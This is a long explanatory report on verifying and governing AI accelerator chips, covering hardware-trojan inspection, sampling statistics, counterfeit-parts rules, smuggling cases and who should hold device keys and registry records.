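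A related method, laminography, can image flat chips without cutting out a sample, and can combine an overview with close-ups. The Swiss researchers used it to image a chip from a 16-nanometre process at a resolution of 18.9 nanometres. In *The Naked Chip*, Levi and Aeppli (2022), who helped develop the technique, claim that no hardware trojan can hide from it. In the text of the article reposted by StatNano (2022), they say that mapping all the wiring of even the most advanced processors takes more than a day, and that they expect to need only hours within a few years.

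The claim is hard to accept as it stands, because a map of the wiring does not show changes that do not alter the wiring. An industry specialist quoted in IEEE Spectrum's *3D X-ray Tech for Easy Reverse Engineering of ICs* also doubted that the earlier version of the technique would keep up with shrinking chips. He thought it better suited to chips from older processes, including many military and space parts, and did not expect chip factories to install synchrotrons.

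Electron microscopes can already show finer detail in very small samples. PARADIM's *3D Imaging at the Atomic Scale* reports imaging prototypes of the next type of transistor, in which the controlling gate surrounds the channel on all sides, sharply enough to measure defects in the thin insulating layer. Such images help engineers improve a manufacturing process, but an inspector has to find one wrong transistor among billions.

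### Taking chips apart

The most thorough check is to grind or etch a chip down to its transistors and photograph them with an electron microscope. Software then compares the pictures with the layout, one standard cell at a time. A standard cell is a small ready-made circuit that performs one simple logical operation, and designers build large chips from huge numbers of them.

Puschner, Moos and colleagues presented the best-known test of this method in 2023. Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* describes the experiment. The team had the design files for four finished chips, which were made with 90-, 65-, 40- and 28-nanometre processes. Because they could not change the chips, Moos changed the files, creating 40 small mismatches between the files and the chips. The others had to find the mismatches without knowing what or where they were.

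They took several thousand images of the lowest layers and found 37 of the 40 changes. All three misses were on the 28-nanometre chip, where a single speck of dust could hide a whole row of cells. The software also wrongly flagged about 500 of the more than 1.5 million cells examined. Puschner called the results a reason for "cautious optimism", and the team expected cleaner rooms, better microscopes and machine learning to improve detection.

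Dorschel and colleagues re-examined the same images to see whether the misses came from poor pictures or from the cells themselves. They compared cells by the positions of their vias, the vertical connections that show up as bright dots, and combined 50 examples of each type of cell to cancel out noise. They scored every pair of cells with the same width but different functions for similarity, from 0 to 1. The average score was 0.35 to 0.37 in the three older processes and 0.5 at 28 nanometres.

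At 28 nanometres, five pairs of cells had identical patterns of dots but different functions. There was one such pair at 90 nanometres, one at 40, and none at 65. Better pictures of the same kind therefore can't distinguish every cell. Dorschel and colleagues expect this problem to get worse as chips shrink further, although they had only one chip from each process.

Their method did improve detection. Of the original 40 changes, 24 replaced one standard cell with another. Puschner's team had found 21 of these, and the new method found all 24. It also reduced false alarms at 28 nanometres from 343 to 91, but at 65 nanometres it raised them from 6 to more than 5,000, because bright flaws in the pictures looked like dots. The computing and human review for the 28-nanometre chip took a little over a day on a laptop, after the much more expensive work of preparing and photographing the chip.

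To show what a careful attacker could do, Dorschel and colleagues altered two designs for Ibex, a small open-source processor core. They replaced three cells in one design and two in the other with look-alikes, which made the processor's check of a program's permissions always pass. A change like this in a root of trust could let ordinary software read the device key. The researchers simulated the altered designs but did not manufacture them, and used the earlier photographs to show that an inspector would see no difference. Anyone who tried a forbidden operation would soon notice the fault, and hiding it better would require more changes.

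To defend against this particular attack, a factory mandate could require designers to avoid the look-alike cells, which would leave an attacker no place to make an invisible swap. When Dorschel and colleagues excluded nine types of cell from their 28-nanometre design, its area, speed and power use each worsened by less than 0.05 per cent. They also want foundries to design future cells so that no two have the same pattern of dots.

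But the defence works only against attackers who swap one cell from the foundry's library for another. Dorschel and colleagues say "no practical defenses are feasible" against an attacker with essentially unlimited control of production. This matters to a regulator because the foundry would also sign the certificate.

The standard example of a subtler change is *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans* (2013), by Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues. Dopants are impurities that manufacturers add to silicon to control how it conducts. The researchers altered only the dopants in some transistors, leaving the wiring and the shapes of the circuits unchanged. In one example, they weakened a random-number generator based on the one in Intel's processors, and its built-in self-test did not detect the change. If an AI chip generated its own device key, a similar fault could make the key guessable, and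 the chip would still pass attestation.

Becker's team expected the change to escape inspection under a microscope. But a year later, Sugawara, Suzuki and colleagues showed in *Reversing Stealthy Dopant-Level Circuits* that an electron microscope could distinguish the different kinds of doping once they had stripped a test chip down to the contacts above its transistors. The 2015 paper on self-tests described inspecting a whole chip this way as extremely difficult in practice for large, advanced designs. In 2026 Dorschel and colleagues still expected high costs and operational problems, and recommended the method only where the extra assurance would justify the expense.

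The chips in these experiments differ greatly from a current accelerator. The smallest process that Puschner's team tested, 28 nanometres, entered mass production around 2011. TSMC makes the MI355X's compute dies with a 3-nanometre process, about six generations later. (Process names no longer match any actual measurement on the chip.) The Swiss X-ray work examined a chip made with a 7-nanometre process, close to the 6-nanometre one that TSMC uses for the MI355X's other dies, but it covered only a tiny part of the chip.

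The difference in size may matter as much. Puschner's software raised about one false alarm for every 3,000 cells. At that rate, an accelerator with a billion cells would produce more than 300,000 alarms, each of which a person or program would have to resolve. Inspectors could reduce the work by photographing only the root of trust and its connections, but they would risk missing a trojan elsewhere that bypassed the root of trust.

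### How many chips to check

Testing a chip destroys it, so inspectors can only test a sample. Shavit's formula for finding a forbidden training run works here too. If a share *f* of chips lacks the required feature, the probability that *n* random checks find none of them is (1 − *f*)^*n*. To be 95 per cent confident of finding at least one, inspectors need this probability to be no more than 0.05. When *f* is 1 per cent, *n* has to be at least log(0.05) / log(0.99), which is just over 298, so inspectors need 299 checks. The size of the batch hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the sample, so 299 checks work about as well for a million chips as for 100,000.

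| Share of chips without the feature | Checks needed for 95 per cent confidence |
|---|---|
| 0.1 per cent | 2,995 |
| 1 per cent | 299 |
| 10 per cent | 29 |
| 50 per cent | 5 |
| 100 per cent | 1 |

Finding no bad chips in a sample of 299 does not show that every chip is good. If 0.5 per cent were bad, the sample would miss them all about 22 per cent of the time, and a production run of a million would contain 5,000 bad chips. The calculation also assumes that the inspectors choose the sample, because a factory that chose its own could include only good chips.

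The number of checks needed also depends on how reliably the test detects a fault. If it detects only half of the bad chips, a fault in 1 per cent of chips is as hard to find as one in 0.5 per cent, and the number of checks rises from 299 to 598. If the test can't detect the fault, as with look-alike cells under an ordinary electron microscope, no number of checks is enough.

Sampling is therefore a poor way to look for missing keys. Keys are provisioned one chip at a time, and the process can fail on a single chip, so *f* may be tiny. But attestation is cheap enough that the factory can test every chip, and a regulator can repeat the test on any chip. Destructive tests are much more expensive. At the price in the treaty draft by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, about $500,000 for 16 H100s, taking apart 299 chips would destroy about $9.3 million worth of hardware, not counting laboratory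 fees.

A change to the masks, or to the layout behind them, normally affects every chip of a design, so *f* is 100 per cent. Any one chip then contains the evidence, and a test that detects the fault only half the time will very probably find it at least once in five chips. Inspectors should therefore spend their money on examining a few chips thoroughly. They would have to repeat this for every die design in the package and each time the designer revised the masks.

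A foundry that expected inspections could make a second set of masks and use it for only some wafers, or change the processing of one batch. This would be expensive and involve more people, but it would lower *f* again and raise the number of destructive tests needed. Baker and colleagues suggest dismantling a random sample of chips, overseeing manufacturing, or doing both. Continuous monitoring of the production line, which Shavit proposes, would make a secret second set of masks harder to use.

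The level of confidence needed depends on what the inspections are for. Ansari argues that governance hardware should meet the standard of nuclear inspections, under which tampering should leave evidence that inspectors can find, but need not be impossible. A 50 per cent chance of discovery might deter a company with a lot to lose, and inspectors can achieve that by checking only 69 chips when 1 per cent are bad. A government that expected to gain a military advantage might accept a much higher risk of discovery.

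### The US Trusted Foundry programme

Because finished chips are hard to check, the US Department of Defense has tried certifying the companies that make them. Its Trusted Foundry programme dates from the early 2000s, when American officials worried that the military would come to depend on chips from foreign factories. The Defense Microelectronics Activity, a Pentagon agency, accredits companies for particular steps such as design, mask-making, fabrication, packaging and testing. The criteria include who owns the company, who has access to the work and how the company tracks designs and wafers. A military buyer can then use an unbroken chain of accredited suppliers, which also reduces the risk of relabelled and cloned parts.

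An accredited foundry's certificate means that the foundry followed approved procedures. It does not verify any individual chip, and a trusted employee could still make an unnoticed change. But the procedures can prevent tampering that no microscope would find later, including changes to dopants. Baker and colleagues mention the programme as one possible way for a verifier to gain confidence in hardware without asking a designer to publish its design.

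The programme has had trouble keeping up with technology. IBM, its first main foundry, handed its chip factories over to GlobalFoundries in 2015. GlobalFoundries took over the central role in the programme but stopped developing a 7-nanometre process in 2018, so it can't make anything like the MI355X. The military is also a small customer by chip industry standards, and advanced factories need far larger orders to cover their costs.

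A factory mandate would have more leverage, because TSMC would have to comply for its ordinary commercial business. But the Pentagon accredits companies that volunteer and mostly operate under American law, whereas a mandate would require a Taiwanese company to let auditors into its most valuable factories, including the room where chips receive their keys. The auditors' report would probably satisfy Washington, but a rival government would want to send in its own inspectors too, or to choose finished chips and take them apart.

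## What rules against counterfeit electronic parts have achieved

The Trusted Foundry programme accredits companies that volunteer for it. The Pentagon also has rules for the much wider trade in ordinary electronic parts, where some sellers forge labels and paperwork for a living. Most of those rules are more than a decade old, so they offer some evidence of how well certificates and tracing work against deliberate fraud.

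### The kinds of counterfeit

Recycled parts are probably the most familiar counterfeits. Workers strip used chips from scrapped circuit boards, clean them and sell them as new. A witness told the Senate Armed Services Committee (2012) that he had seen pavements in China covered with components taken from electronic waste. To make relabelled parts, counterfeiters grind off the original lettering and print a higher grade, so an office-grade chip passes for one built to survive in an aircraft.

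An overproduced part is one that the authorized factory makes beyond the order and sells privately. A cloned part is a copy that another manufacturer makes from a stolen or reverse-engineered design. Sometimes only the paperwork is false, as when a seller forges a test report for an untested part that may be sound.

The features discussed so far would expose some of these frauds and not others.

| Counterfeit | Would a number fused into the chip expose it? | Would live attestation expose it? |
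|---|---|---|
| Recycled | Yes, if the buyer can look up when the chip was first sold | Only with the same sales record, because the key is genuine |
| Relabelled | Yes, if the number identifies the model | Yes |
| Overproduced | Yes, if the designer has a complete list of the chips it ordered | Yes, unless the factory can issue certificates itself |
| Cloned | Not if the copier has also copied a genuine number | Yes, unless the copier has stolen a key |
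| Sold with false papers | Only if the papers misstate the chip's identity | Only if the papers misstate the chip's identity or firmware |

The table is based on how the features work, not on trials. Many counterfeit parts are too simple to store a cryptographic key.

Counting parts can reveal counterfeits without any need to test them. Akhoundov's *2025 Annual Report* for ERAI, a company that collects reports of suspect parts from the electronics trade, gives an example. Omnetics, a connector maker, learned that distributors in China were offering more of its products than it had ever made. Supporters of a factory mandate see the same advantage in an accurate count of accelerators.

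### What the Senate found

The Senate Armed Services Committee spent a year investigating counterfeits in the military's supply chain. It identified about 1,800 suspected cases from 2009 and 2010, involving more than a million parts from over 650 companies. It traced the parts in more than 100 of these cases, and over 70 per cent led back to China. Britain and Canada came next, partly because dealers there were reselling Chinese parts. One dealer in Shenzhen, Hong Dark, supplied about 84,000 suspect parts, some of which went into collision-avoidance systems for military aircraft.

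Paperwork revealed little of this. Suspect parts in filters for a Navy helicopter had changed hands five times before they reached the Raytheon subcontractor that built the filters. Neither Raytheon nor the Pentagon knew that the parts came from a company in Shenzhen until the committee told them.

Testing also failed when a supplier chose the samples, which matters for any scheme based on sampling. A Chinese supplier sent 18 memory chips of its choosing to the American distributor of L-3 Communications, a defence contractor. The chips passed as authentic, and the supplier then sold L-3 more than ten thousand, which the committee describes as counterfeit. L-3's rules at the time allowed it to accept them without independent tests.

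The test gave the buyer almost no information because the supplier chose the sample. The sample size mattered less. If the distributor had drawn its 18 chips at random from a delivery in which only a fifth were fake, the chance of missing every fake would have been 0.8¹⁸, or about 2 per cent, provided that the tests could recognise a fake.

### Who must detect, trace and report, and who pays

The U.S. Congress responded before the committee had published its report. Section 818 of the 2012 defence act, which President Obama signed on 31 December 2011, required the Pentagon to write rules on counterfeit electronics for itself and its contractors. *Counterfeit Parts* (2016) reviews those rules for the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. According to the report, the rules apply directly to prime contractors under the government's cost accounting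 standards, generally companies with at least $50 million in government contracts. These companies must have a system for detecting and avoiding counterfeits and require their subcontractors to do the same.

They must also report each suspected counterfeit within 60 days to the Government-Industry Data Exchange Program (GIDEP), a shared database of faulty parts. The deadline is meant to give other buyers warning before they install the same part.

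Section 818 also shifted more of the cost of counterfeits to contractors. Government contracts had sometimes let a contractor recover the cost of replacing counterfeits that it had failed to notice, although Raytheon and BAE made their own suppliers pay for defective goods. Under the rule that GAO described in 2016, the contractor bears the cost unless it has an approved detection system, the government supplied the parts, and the contractor reported the problem within 60 days of learning of it. A commentary in the National Law Review said that the Pentagon's clauses came close to strict liability, which makes a company responsible whether or not it was careless.

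The clause that deals with tracing, *Sources of Electronic Parts* (2023), sets an order in which contractors must look for parts:

1. They must first try the original manufacturer, its authorised suppliers, or dealers who buy only from those two.
2. If none of these has the part and nobody makes it any more, contractors may use another supplier that they have vetted, but they take responsibility for whether its parts are authentic.
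3. If they have to buy elsewhere, or can't confirm that a part is unused, they must notify the government and have the part inspected, tested and authenticated.

A contractor must also be able to track each part from its manufacturer to the government's acceptance of the product. If the records have a gap, the contractor must have the part tested. Original manufacturers are exempt from the tracking requirement, and contractors don't have to include the clause in subcontracts with them. The checks therefore apply to the companies that handle a part after it leaves the factory, and the factory itself is presumed trustworthy.

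Under the Pentagon's *Class Deviation* (2026), contracting officers have used a revised version of the quality rules since 1 February 2026, as part of an effort to remove regulations that are neither required by statute nor essential. The wording of the counterfeit-parts rules may have changed, but their core should remain because Section 818 requires rules of this kind.

### Fewer reports, but not clearly fewer counterfeits

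Reports to GIDEP fell sharply after Congress acted. Defense News' *GAO* (2016) gives just over 250 for fiscal year 2011, about 125 for 2012, and around 50 or fewer in each of the next three years. Officials and contractors told GAO that they were seeing fewer counterfeits, partly because they had become stricter about which independent dealers they used. They also said that companies had searched their old stock in 2011 and 2012 because of attention from Congress, and that a temporary amnesty had let people file reports without naming a supplier, both of which would have inflated the early numbers.

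Some of the fall in reports, though, was due to underreporting. The Navy runs a database of defective parts that several military agencies use, and GAO found 268 entries in it marked as suspected counterfeits. Only 10 had clearly been reported to GIDEP. The Defense Logistics Agency (DLA), which buys about 90 per cent of the military's repair parts, was responsible for deciding whether to report 148 of them and had reported one.

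DLA waited for criminal investigations to confirm that parts were counterfeit, which could take five to seven years. Until then, it reported the parts only as defective, and only to other government users. One DLA official told the auditors that he knew about the rule on suspected counterfeits and disagreed with it.

Some contractors hesitated to report suspected counterfeits because they feared that the supplier would sue them if the part turned out to be genuine, even though section 818 protects companies that report after a reasonable effort to check. Four of the seven contractors that GAO interviewed had met resistance from subcontractors who thought the rules didn't apply to them. The Pentagon agency that oversees contractors had not yet reviewed a single contract for compliance with the 2014 requirement.

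ERAI, which keeps reporters anonymous, received more than 4,000 reports of suspected counterfeits between 2011 and 2015, over seven times as many as GIDEP. GAO did not check ERAI's data, which cover commercial as well as military buyers, but officials attributed much of the difference to anonymity. In response to GAO's 2016 audit, the Pentagon clarified that December how it would judge contractors' systems, but according to GAO it did not issue the instruction on overseeing GIDEP reports until August 2022.

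A factory mandate would depend on similar reports, and companies could be even more reluctant to file them. A contractor who reports a fake part is accusing another company, but a packager who reports 200 accelerators missing from its own floor is implicating itself.

Recent industry counts don't show whether counterfeiting has declined. ERAI's *2024 Annual Report* lists 1,055 suspect or defective parts, the most since 2015, but 248 of them came from a single US government batch. Akhoundov counts 748 for 2025, a fall of about 29 per cent, or about 7 per cent without that batch. About 69 per cent of the 2025 reports, or some 515 parts, involved suspected counterfeits, compared with an average of at least 800 a year from 2011 to 2015. That would be a substantial fall if ERAI counted the same way throughout.

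But these reports of counterfeit parts are voluntary and come from companies worldwide. More than 60 per cent of those for 2025 came from outside the United States, and original manufacturers filed only 4 per cent. The number of reports could fall because companies buy more carefully or because they have stopped reporting.

The 2025 figures also support the earlier point that counterfeit parts can work. Of the suspected counterfeits, 24 per cent had passed electrical tests and 12 per cent had failed them. Akhoundov suspects that the true pass rate is higher, because companies often leave successful tests out of their reports. He suggests that high-end AI components are harder to counterfeit because they are complex and regulated, which may partly explain why reports did not rise with chip sales in 2025.

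### Marking the part with DNA

The Defense Logistics Agency (DLA) tried to make chips traceable without relying on paperwork by marking the chips. From 15 November 2012, its contracts for microcircuits required a mark containing plant DNA. The Defense Logistics Agency (2016) names Applied DNA Sciences as the only supplier of the process. DLA's guidance for sellers, *Frequently Asked Questions for DNA Marking*, allowed "no exceptions", even for a chip's original manufacturer.

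*DNA marking of ICs still causing discontent* (McHale, 2015) reports that manufacturers and authorised distributors objected to the Defense Logistics Agency's (DLA) DNA marking requirement. A company selling its own genuine chips had to add a proprietary mark to prove what its own records already showed. DLA offered to cover the cost (Keller, *Defense Logistics Agency to reimburse semiconductor makers for costs of DNA marking*), but dropped the requirement about two years after it began. Since 15 December 2014, DLA has marked the chips in its own laboratory in Columbus, Ohio. *US DLA to Centralize DNA Marking of Components* (Circuits Assembly) reports that the agency wanted to cut costs and get as many suppliers as possible to take part. Aerospace Manufacturing and Design (2014) estimated that DLA would mark about 85,000 chips a year.

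The move changed what the mark proves. A manufacturer's mark could have shown that a chip came from the real factory. DLA's mark proves only that the chip passed DLA's inspection and its check of the documents tracing the chip to the manufacturer. If a counterfeit with forged documents passed, it would leave the laboratory with a genuine mark. A device key has the same weakness, since a dishonest or careless operator could certify the wrong chip during provisioning.

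The DNA requirement also tied the military to one company. In March 2021, after repeated market research, the Defense Logistics Agency (2021) still found that only Applied DNA Sciences could do the work. In another notice, the agency asked companies to propose alternatives, explaining that it needs to trace individual chips after they have been taken out of their packaging.

A factory mandate would give regulators more leverage over TSMC than DLA had over microcircuit makers, so DLA's retreat is less of a concern than the risk of depending on one supplier. A rule that requires a particular product could create that dependence, and a published design such as Caliptra would reduce the risk.

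### SHIELD and shared records

DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, planned a more ambitious tag called SHIELD, short for Supply Chain Hardware Integrity for Electronics Defense. Manufacturers would have inserted a microscopic chip into each part at the factory, with a unique identifier that a buyer could authenticate and sensors that would record what had happened to the part. The design resembles an identity mandate with some protection against recycling, because a used part would carry evidence of its past. In its announcement, DARPA called for a tag a tenth of a millimetre wide that would cost less than a penny.

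DARPA awarded a development contract for SHIELD in January 2015 and hoped to begin field trials within three years, then pass the technology to industry. An industry official told GAO that success would depend on whether manufacturers were willing to install it. SHIELD evidently did not become DLA's replacement for DNA marking, since the agency was still relying on Applied DNA Sciences six years after the contract. A working prototype would not have been enough, because no rule required manufacturers to use the tag. Requiring factories to install it would remove that obstacle, but as with a separate security chip, a thief could still move the tag to another part unless removing it destroyed the tag or the original part.

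Current work on traceability focuses more on shared records. SEMI, the trade body that writes many of the chip industry's manufacturing standards, has one standard for authenticating chips through codes on their packages and another, T23, for following individual devices through the supply chain. In a 2024 draft, NIST proposed a common framework for linking the records that separate companies keep, such as those of making, shipping and receiving a part, so that a buyer could trace the part back through them.

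Shared records could have shown Raytheon's subcontractor that its filter parts had come from Shenzhen through five sellers. Companies would still have to enter accurate information, since a dealer can sign a false record. As with AMD's provenance service, most chips would be linked to their records only by a printed code. The section "Who would hold the keys and the records" discusses how a registry of accelerators might handle these problems.

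### The Super Micro servers

A recent prosecution involves the same weakness in AI hardware. On 19 March 2026 the US Justice Department unsealed an indictment of three men connected with the American server maker Super Micro, including a co-founder who was also a board member and senior vice president. Prosecutors allege that they conspired to sell servers containing restricted GPUs to buyers in China, in a scheme worth billions of dollars.

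According to Avellar and Grunewald, the defendants allegedly prepared for an inspection by setting up non-working replicas, with manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers, in place of servers already on their way to China. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the facility's law firm while the inspectors were there. The men are also accused of using hair dryers to remove and attach labels, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pass the Chip Security Act* (2026), an opinion article in favour of the bill. No court has yet tested these allegations.

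If the account is right, an inspector who compared stickers with a list would have found nothing wrong, but switching on a replica would have exposed it. Avellar and Grunewald also recommend that inspectors examine labels for tampering and check the identity of the company's representatives against names supplied in advance.

A live cryptographic check would be harder to fake than a power light. A dummy server can't sign a challenge, so if every server in the room were a dummy, one attempt would reveal it. A better-prepared smuggler could install cheap working computers that relayed the challenge to the real GPUs in China. To catch this, the inspector would need to disconnect the machines from outside networks first or time the replies.

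The check also has practical limits. Some servers don't support NVIDIA's attestation, and the check would fail if the smugglers had copied the keys, though copying a key from a protected chip is far harder than moving a sticker. The section "What happens when a chip's keys are extracted" discusses this risk.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Counterfeiters need buyers to accept their parts, which gives buyers a chance to test them, while smugglers try to keep real chips hidden. The Super Micro case allegedly involved both, with replicas meant to pass inspection so that nobody would look for the original chips. Attestation could expose the replicas, but it would not find the originals if their new owner kept them offline.

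Buyers of counterfeit chips also have more reason to complain than buyers of smuggled ones. A contractor that buys fake chips has lost money and may have endangered a pilot, yet many contractors and agencies did not report the fakes they found. The buyer of a smuggled accelerator got what it paid for. Section 818 could give contractors a further reason to look for fakes by making them pay for replacements, but a foundry loses nothing when a reseller diverts a chip two sales later. A factory mandate would therefore need a penalty for chips the factory can't account for, and a separate measure for chips that disappear after they leave.

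In other respects accelerators are easier to trace than the parts that section 818 was written for. About 60 per cent of the parts reported to ERAI in 2025 were obsolete. Buyers often turn to unfamiliar dealers for such parts because the manufacturer no longer sells them. Accelerators come new from a handful of designers, so at least the first sale should be easy to record. But an accelerator is worth much more effort to steal or divert than a replacement memory chip.

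The adversary may also be more capable than the dealers in the Senate's report, who mostly sold old or relabelled parts. Many of those dealers got away with it. A government could forge better papers or put pressure on the factory that issues them. The American rules exempt original manufacturers from tracing on the assumption that a part is genuine if it came from its maker. A treaty between rivals could not rely on that assumption, because one side might suspect the maker itself.

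## Who would hold the keys and the records

A certificate can be trusted only as far as the people who can issue it. A factory mandate would create at least six separate powers over keys and records, which could be divided among different companies or agencies.

| Power | Who holds it now | What a dishonest or coerced holder could do |
|---|---|---|
| Generating device keys | The chip itself or a station at the factory, depending on the product | Keep copies and impersonate genuine chips |
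| Signing certificates | The designer | Vouch for chips that do not exist, or refuse to vouch for real ones |
| Signing firmware | The designer, sometimes jointly with the chip's owner | Release a version that leaks data, gives false reports or slows the chip |
| Issuing operating licences | Nobody, because no accelerator on sale needs one | Shut down a customer or country, or secretly license a friend |
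| Keeping the registry | No public body; companies keep their own production records | Delete diverted chips or add imaginary ones |
| Reading the registry | Staff of those companies | Pass customer lists and data-centre locations to a competitor, a thief or an army |

NVIDIA signs both the certificates and the firmware for its own accelerators, and it keeps many of the production records. This is efficient, but an intruder or a court could obtain the signing keys and those records from a single company.

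Having one organisation both sign certificates and keep the registry is one of the more dangerous combinations. Suppose a reseller has diverted 1,000 registered chips to a banned buyer and expects an inspection. It needs 1,000 believable stand-ins or a registry that no longer lists the missing chips. A corrupt official who did both jobs could supply either. If separate organisations did these jobs, the reseller would have to corrupt both or hope that nobody compared their records.

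A cloud company that commissions its own chip may also want to issue the certificates itself. The factory would then ship chips that contain a secret but have no certificate. A mandate could deal with this by requiring the packager to register each chip's public key before shipping it.

### What a thief in the factory could take

A chip gets its secret either by injection, in which factory equipment writes the secret into the chip, or by self-generation, in which the chip makes its own. NVIDIA burns the H100's key into fuses, but that doesn't show which method it uses.

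OpenTitan's *Device Provisioning* works through both methods for an open-source security chip. The project assumes that neither the foundry nor the packager can keep a secret. It therefore puts a hardware security module, or HSM, on the test floor. An HSM is a sealed computer that uses keys without letting anyone copy them out. Injection then takes four steps:

1. The test station unlocks the chip with a token, which works like a password, and loads set-up software. The chip checks the software's signature.
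2. The chip makes a temporary key pair. It sends out the public half with a tag, a short code that it computes from a secret it shares with the HSM.
3. The HSM checks the tag, generates the chip's permanent secrets and certificate, and encrypts them so that only this chip can read them.
4. The station passes the encrypted package to the chip, which decrypts and stores the contents.

With self-generation, the chip generates its permanent secrets with its own random number generator and sends out a public key with a tag. The hardware security module (HSM) checks the tag and signs a certificate for the key.

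With either method, a technician who records everything that passes through the test station gets no device secrets. The methods differ if a thief controls the hardware security module (HSM), perhaps by bribing the people who run it. With injection, a thief who controlled the HSM for a week on a line that provisions 10,000 chips a day could copy the secrets of 70,000 genuine chips and impersonate them for years, and the factory's records would look normal.

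If chips generate their own keys, the thief learns no secrets but can have the HSM certify keys made on an ordinary computer. If the thief adds 1,000 of these, the HSM will have signed 71,000 certificates for 70,000 chips, and an auditor who compares the totals will notice. A careful thief would use the identities of chips that had failed testing, so the auditor also has to count the scrapped chips.

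Having each chip generate its own secrets is therefore the better default for a mandate, although it depends on the chip's random-number generator. A foundry that weakened the generator, as Becker's team did in an experiment by altering dopants, could guess the secrets later. Using a hardware security module to supply the randomness avoids that problem. The Open Compute Project's Caliptra specification allows either method.

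Under the same specification, manufacturers should consider two other frauds. Someone could inject one secret into several chips, so that several accelerators would share an identity and appear in a registry as one. Someone could also intercept a chip's request for a certificate and replace it with their own. Caliptra's first version left manufacturers to deal with substitution, while the second protects the request with a tag.

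OpenTitan's tag is secure only if the foundry and the packager do not collude to attack it, although the project considers some mitigations. That assumption is weaker when one company does both jobs, as TSMC does for the MI355X. An outside auditor on the test floor might then help more than another layer of encryption.

Work on the test floor also determines whose firmware the chip will run. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Subsystem Provisioning Guide* recommends a sequence in which the tester burns in the chip's secret seed and hashes of the public keys that the chip will accept for firmware. A tester who burned in a different hash could make a chip that ran someone else's firmware. A live attestation test at the end of the line should catch the substitution if the circuits that measure the firmware are sound.

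Caliptra lets a buyer limit the harm from an earlier theft of a chip's secret by adding random numbers to spare fuses when the chip arrives. The chip derives a new identity from the old secret and the new numbers, and a thief who knows only the old secret can't reproduce it. The buyer still has to make sure that the first enrolment involves the real chip, because the thief could impersonate it then. A regulator would have to supervise this step, since it may not trust the buyer, but one inspection at installation could give it a key that no thief in the factory had seen.

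### Accredited SIM-card and smartcard factories

Makers of SIM cards and bank cards have handled secrets on production lines for decades. A traditional SIM contains a secret number that the phone company must also know, so the factory creates the number and sends the company a copy. This resembles key injection, except that an additional copy of every secret is sent outside the factory.

Documents leaked by Edward Snowden and published by The Intercept in 2015 describe how British and American intelligence agencies tried to collect SIM card keys from Gemalto, then the largest SIM maker. The agencies targeted the files of keys that Gemalto exchanged with phone companies, rather than the machines that made the cards. Gemalto concluded that an attack had probably taken place in 2010 and 2011, but said that it had reached only office networks and could not have led to a massive theft of keys.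 An accelerator that generates its own key avoids the need to transfer it, because attestation doesn't require anyone else to have a copy.

The GSMA, the trade association of mobile operators, accredits SIM factories by auditing their buildings, staff checks, computer networks, handling of keys and stock control. The certificates expire, so factories must pass regular audits to keep them. The payment-card industry has similar rules for factories that make and personalise bank cards. These factories must account for cards at each stage and destroy rejects under supervision.

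These audits are a closer model for a factory mandate than the Trusted Foundry programme, because they cover commercial factories in many countries and concentrate on the room where secrets are put into products. A phone company can refuse to buy from an unaccredited factory. However, customers under either programme are not normally trying to deceive the auditor. A government that wanted unregistered accelerators might order a factory on its territory to hide some, and a scheduled audit would be a weak defence against that.

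### Designers, foundries and governments as custodians

Leaving the keys with the designer would need the least new infrastructure. Designers already run certificate services, understand their chips and lose customers if their keys leak. But a designer would be vouching for products it sells, and it has to obey the courts of its own country. A regulator would also have to recognise a separate root certificate for each designer, including start-ups with little experience of protecting root keys.

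The foundry has less interest in any particular sale. But giving it the designers' keys would go against OpenTitan's assumption that factories can't keep secrets, and it would make TSMC an even more valuable target. The foundry could instead use its own key to sign a statement of how many dies it made from which masks, and the packager could sign another for the finished chips. The designer would still certify each device key. To add a ghost chip unnoticed, a fraudster would need false statements from all three.

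The Open Compute Project's draft on device identity offers another way to divide the work, in which a chip can carry certificates from several authorities at once, such as its designer, a data-centre operator and a tenant. The operator has to trust the designer's certificate only when it issues its own. If a thief stole the designer's signing key a year later, the operator could still recognise the chips it had already enrolled. A government could enrol chips in the same way, although, as the first section explained, not all hardware accepts outside certificates.

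If a government kept the keys itself, it could act without waiting for a company, but foreign buyers would have to trust it. It would need only public keys and certificates to check an attestation, and its own signing key to issue licences or approve firmware. It would never need copies of device keys, which the Clipper scheme did require.

### Why the Clipper chip's two escrow agents were not enough

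The White House announced the Clipper chip in April 1993 as a way to encrypt telephone calls while still letting police listen with legal authority. Each chip had its own 80-bit key. The manufacturer programmed the chips in a guarded facility, and the government split each key between two escrow agents, the standards agency NIST and a division of the Treasury Department.

A one-digit example shows how the split worked. Suppose the key is 7. The first agent receives a random digit, say 4, and the second receives 3, because 4 + 3 = 7. (If a sum goes above 9, only its last digit counts.) The first agent learns nothing about the key from the 4, because the other digit could be anything from 0 to 9. The police needed both parts to recover the key, so one corrupt clerk could not give away a caller's key alone.

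The arrangement protected callers against a thief in one agency, but did little to reassure people who distrusted the government, because both agencies answered to the same president. The encryption method was also secret, so outside experts could not examine it for a hidden weakness.

In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, found a flaw in a prototype of a related device. Each chip attached a block of data to a call that let the police identify the chip and recover the call's key. The receiving chip checked the block with a 16-bit checksum, which has only 65,536 possible values, so a user could try random blocks until one passed. Blaze estimated this would take about 42 minutes on average. The call would stay encrypted, but the block would be useless to the police.

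Clipper was voluntary, and buyers could use other encryption that gave no government a key. The telephones sold poorly outside government, and officials had abandoned the scheme by the later 1990s. Buyers would have fewer alternatives under a factory mandate, since few other companies make comparable accelerators. But the mandate would face the same distrust abroad if both holders of a shared key answered to the U.S. government. Blaze's discovery also supports publishing the design of any required feature, because a factory could have certified every Clipper chip as built correctly without finding the flaw.

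### The European root behind the digital tachograph

Since May 2006, new lorries and coaches in the European Union have had to carry a digital tachograph, a device that records speed and driving time so that inspectors can enforce rest breaks. As with an AI chip, the person with physical control of the device may want to falsify its records. Drivers, workshops and police have smartcards that the device recognises.

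The European Commission's Joint Research Centre runs the root authority, which signs certificates for national authorities. These certify the cards and recording units, so the root never handles an individual lorry's device. A dishonest national authority could issue false certificates in its own name, but the root could withdraw its approval of that authority without disrupting the others. A treaty on international road transport extends the system beyond the EU to countries including Turkey, Ukraine and Russia.

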